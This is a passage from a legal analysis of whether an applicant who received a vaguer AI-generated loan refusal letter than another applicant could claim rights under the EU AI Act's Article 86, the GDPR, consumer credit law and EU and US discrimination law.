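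Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86 of the AI Act. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and grading. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The article doesn't mention whether explanations must be equally good for everyone.

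A lender might argue that its letter-writing model is not high-risk because it takes no part in the decision. The lender would still have a duty under Article 86, which arises from using the scoring program, whatever tool writes the explanation. But the argument could affect which requirements apply to the model itself. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the European Commission would treat linked components as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision. A model that drafts a rationale for a loan officer to read before deciding would probably count as part of such a system, but one that only writes letters afterwards might not.

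### When the AI Act's rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The August 2026 date for full enforcement in Veldanda's May 2026 paper is therefore no longer correct.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for the person affected | 2 August 2026 |
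| Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not delay Article 86, because it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026.

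It is less clear whether the right can be used yet. It covers only a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which makes those systems high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. Ms Bello could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to delay the right. The lender could reply that no listed system is legally high-risk until Article 6(2) applies.

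The lender can also argue that the Act does not apply to its system. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III starts to apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, so a literal reading could exempt a lender that keeps using the same scoring system, even after December 2027.

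The introduction to the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, gives some support to the opposite view. It presents the exemption as a way to give providers of high-risk systems enough time, and does not mention removing an affected person's right to an explanation. No court appears to have ruled on either argument, and until one does, Ms Bello would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

### Data protection and consumer credit law in the EU

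The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a firmer right. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right can apply even when a person signs off on the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

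In 2025 the Court said that the explanation given to such a person must enable them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

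The Court held that giving people a complex formula is not enough, but suggested that it could be enough to tell them how different personal data would have changed the result. Ms Adams's letter does this, while Ms Bello's gives only a category of reason. If Ms Bello asked for more and the lender repeated its letter, she would have a good claim under the GDPR.

The lender could not refuse merely by claiming that its method was a trade secret. MLex (2025) reports that the lender would have to bring the claim to an authority or court, which would weigh it against her right to the information.

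The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) adds another right for most consumer loans up to €100,000. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026. If the lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. When the lender refuses a loan, it must tell the borrower about the automated processing and these rights.

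The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), therefore concludes that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR's right does. Article 86 may be mainly useful for decisions that a person makes with help from an AI system, which can fall outside the GDPR's rule. In June 2026, the Commission and Europe's data protection authorities were still preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact (IAPP, 2026).

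BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. That would matter here because Ms Adams received a useful explanation automatically, while Ms Bello would have to know her rights and ask for one.

### Discrimination law in the EU

A fuller explanation would give Ms Bello the information she lacked, but it would not address why Ms Adams received it first. She would need discrimination law for that. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers services available to the public, including loans, and bans treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin.

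The closest precedent is CHEZ (2015), in which a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, compared with less than two metres elsewhere. Residents still received electricity but could hardly read their meters. The Court of Justice considered this treatment unfavourable because it made checking consumption so difficult and was offensive and stigmatising. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether ethnicity was the reason for the practice.

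Like the residents, Ms Bello received the same basic service as others but less information to help her check or respond to it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a terse letter carries much less stigma than meters placed out of reach across a whole district. But the Court also rejected a Bulgarian rule that limited discrimination claims to cases of harm to someone's rights or legitimate interests. This weakens the objection that Ms Bello lost nothing because the lender would have refused her anyway.

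Her claim would be harder to make if the letters had differed because of age or religion. EU law bans discrimination on those grounds in employment but not generally in services, although many national laws ban it there too. The Consumer Credit Directive bans discrimination on more grounds in the conditions for being granted credit, but a letter explaining a refusal is not obviously one of those conditions.

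### Jobs and grades

US federal law has no general duty to tell rejected job applicants why they were rejected, so an applicant who received a worse explanation than others would have to rely mainly on discrimination law. In Muldrow (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer as discriminatory has to show only some harm to a term or condition of employment, not significant harm. A court would have to extend that ruling to treat a worse rejection letter as discrimination, since the applicant was never employed. Applicants have a better argument in the EU, where employment discrimination law covers recruitment conditions as well as the hiring decision.

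For essay feedback, the relevant federal law bars race discrimination in schools that receive federal money. But since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), individuals can sue under that law only for intentional discrimination. As with lending, intent would be hard to prove when a model wrote the feedback.

### What Ms Bello could prove

The table shows the claims Ms Bello might bring if she lived in the United States or in the EU.

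| Claim | What she would need to show | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| US, inadequate reasons | The reason was false or not specific | Poor, since the reason is true and uses standard wording |
| US, disparate treatment | The lender would have sent her the fuller letter if she were White | Arguable |
| US, disparate impact | A neutral practice gives Black applicants worse letters | Poor for most loans unless courts reject the CFPB's view |
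| EU, GDPR or consumer credit law | She asked for an explanation and could not understand or challenge the decision from the reply | Good if the lender only repeats its letter |
| EU, Article 86 | The same, and that the article already covers the system | Uncertain |
| EU, race discrimination | Facts that suggest race explains the difference | Arguable |

The discrimination claims are hard to prove because borrowers rarely see each other's letters. Even if Ms Bello obtained Ms Adams's letter, the two could differ by chance. She would need many test letters, which an audit could supply, showing that applicants with White-sounding names consistently get fuller reasons. The lender would then argue that the names signal social class. A prompt that stated her race would be much stronger evidence than one containing only her name.

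In the United States, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants their race, except for home loans and some other cases, so a lender may have no data for comparing real letters across races. The lender might also be able to keep its own name-swap tests confidential. The regulation protects the results of some voluntary self-tests that create information not found in loan files, provided the lender corrects any likely violation.

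In the EU, if Ms Bello established facts that suggested discrimination, the burden of proof would shift to the lender, which would have to prove that race was not the reason. In Meister (2012), an employment case, the Court held that a refusal to disclose information can be one of those facts. A lender that kept no record of its prompts and test results would struggle to rebut the claim.

Recent changes to the AI Act could also make evidence easier to gather. A new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data such as race when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It doesn't oblige them to look for bias, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Equality bodies can obtain documents kept under the Act through the authorities that supervise AI systems. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions under the Act, according to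 A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These actions could let them compare many borrowers' letters in one case.

Ms Bello would also have to show harm to recover compensation. In TransUnion (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people suing for damages in federal court must show a concrete injury, not just a violation of the law. If she waited six months longer than Ms Adams to reapply because she didn't know the limit, the extra interest she paid on her existing debts could count as a concrete injury. If she had no such loss, she could argue that unequal treatment is itself an injury, which the Court has accepted in other discrimination cases. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an individual can also win up to $10,000 in punitive damages from a private lender, even without a financial loss.
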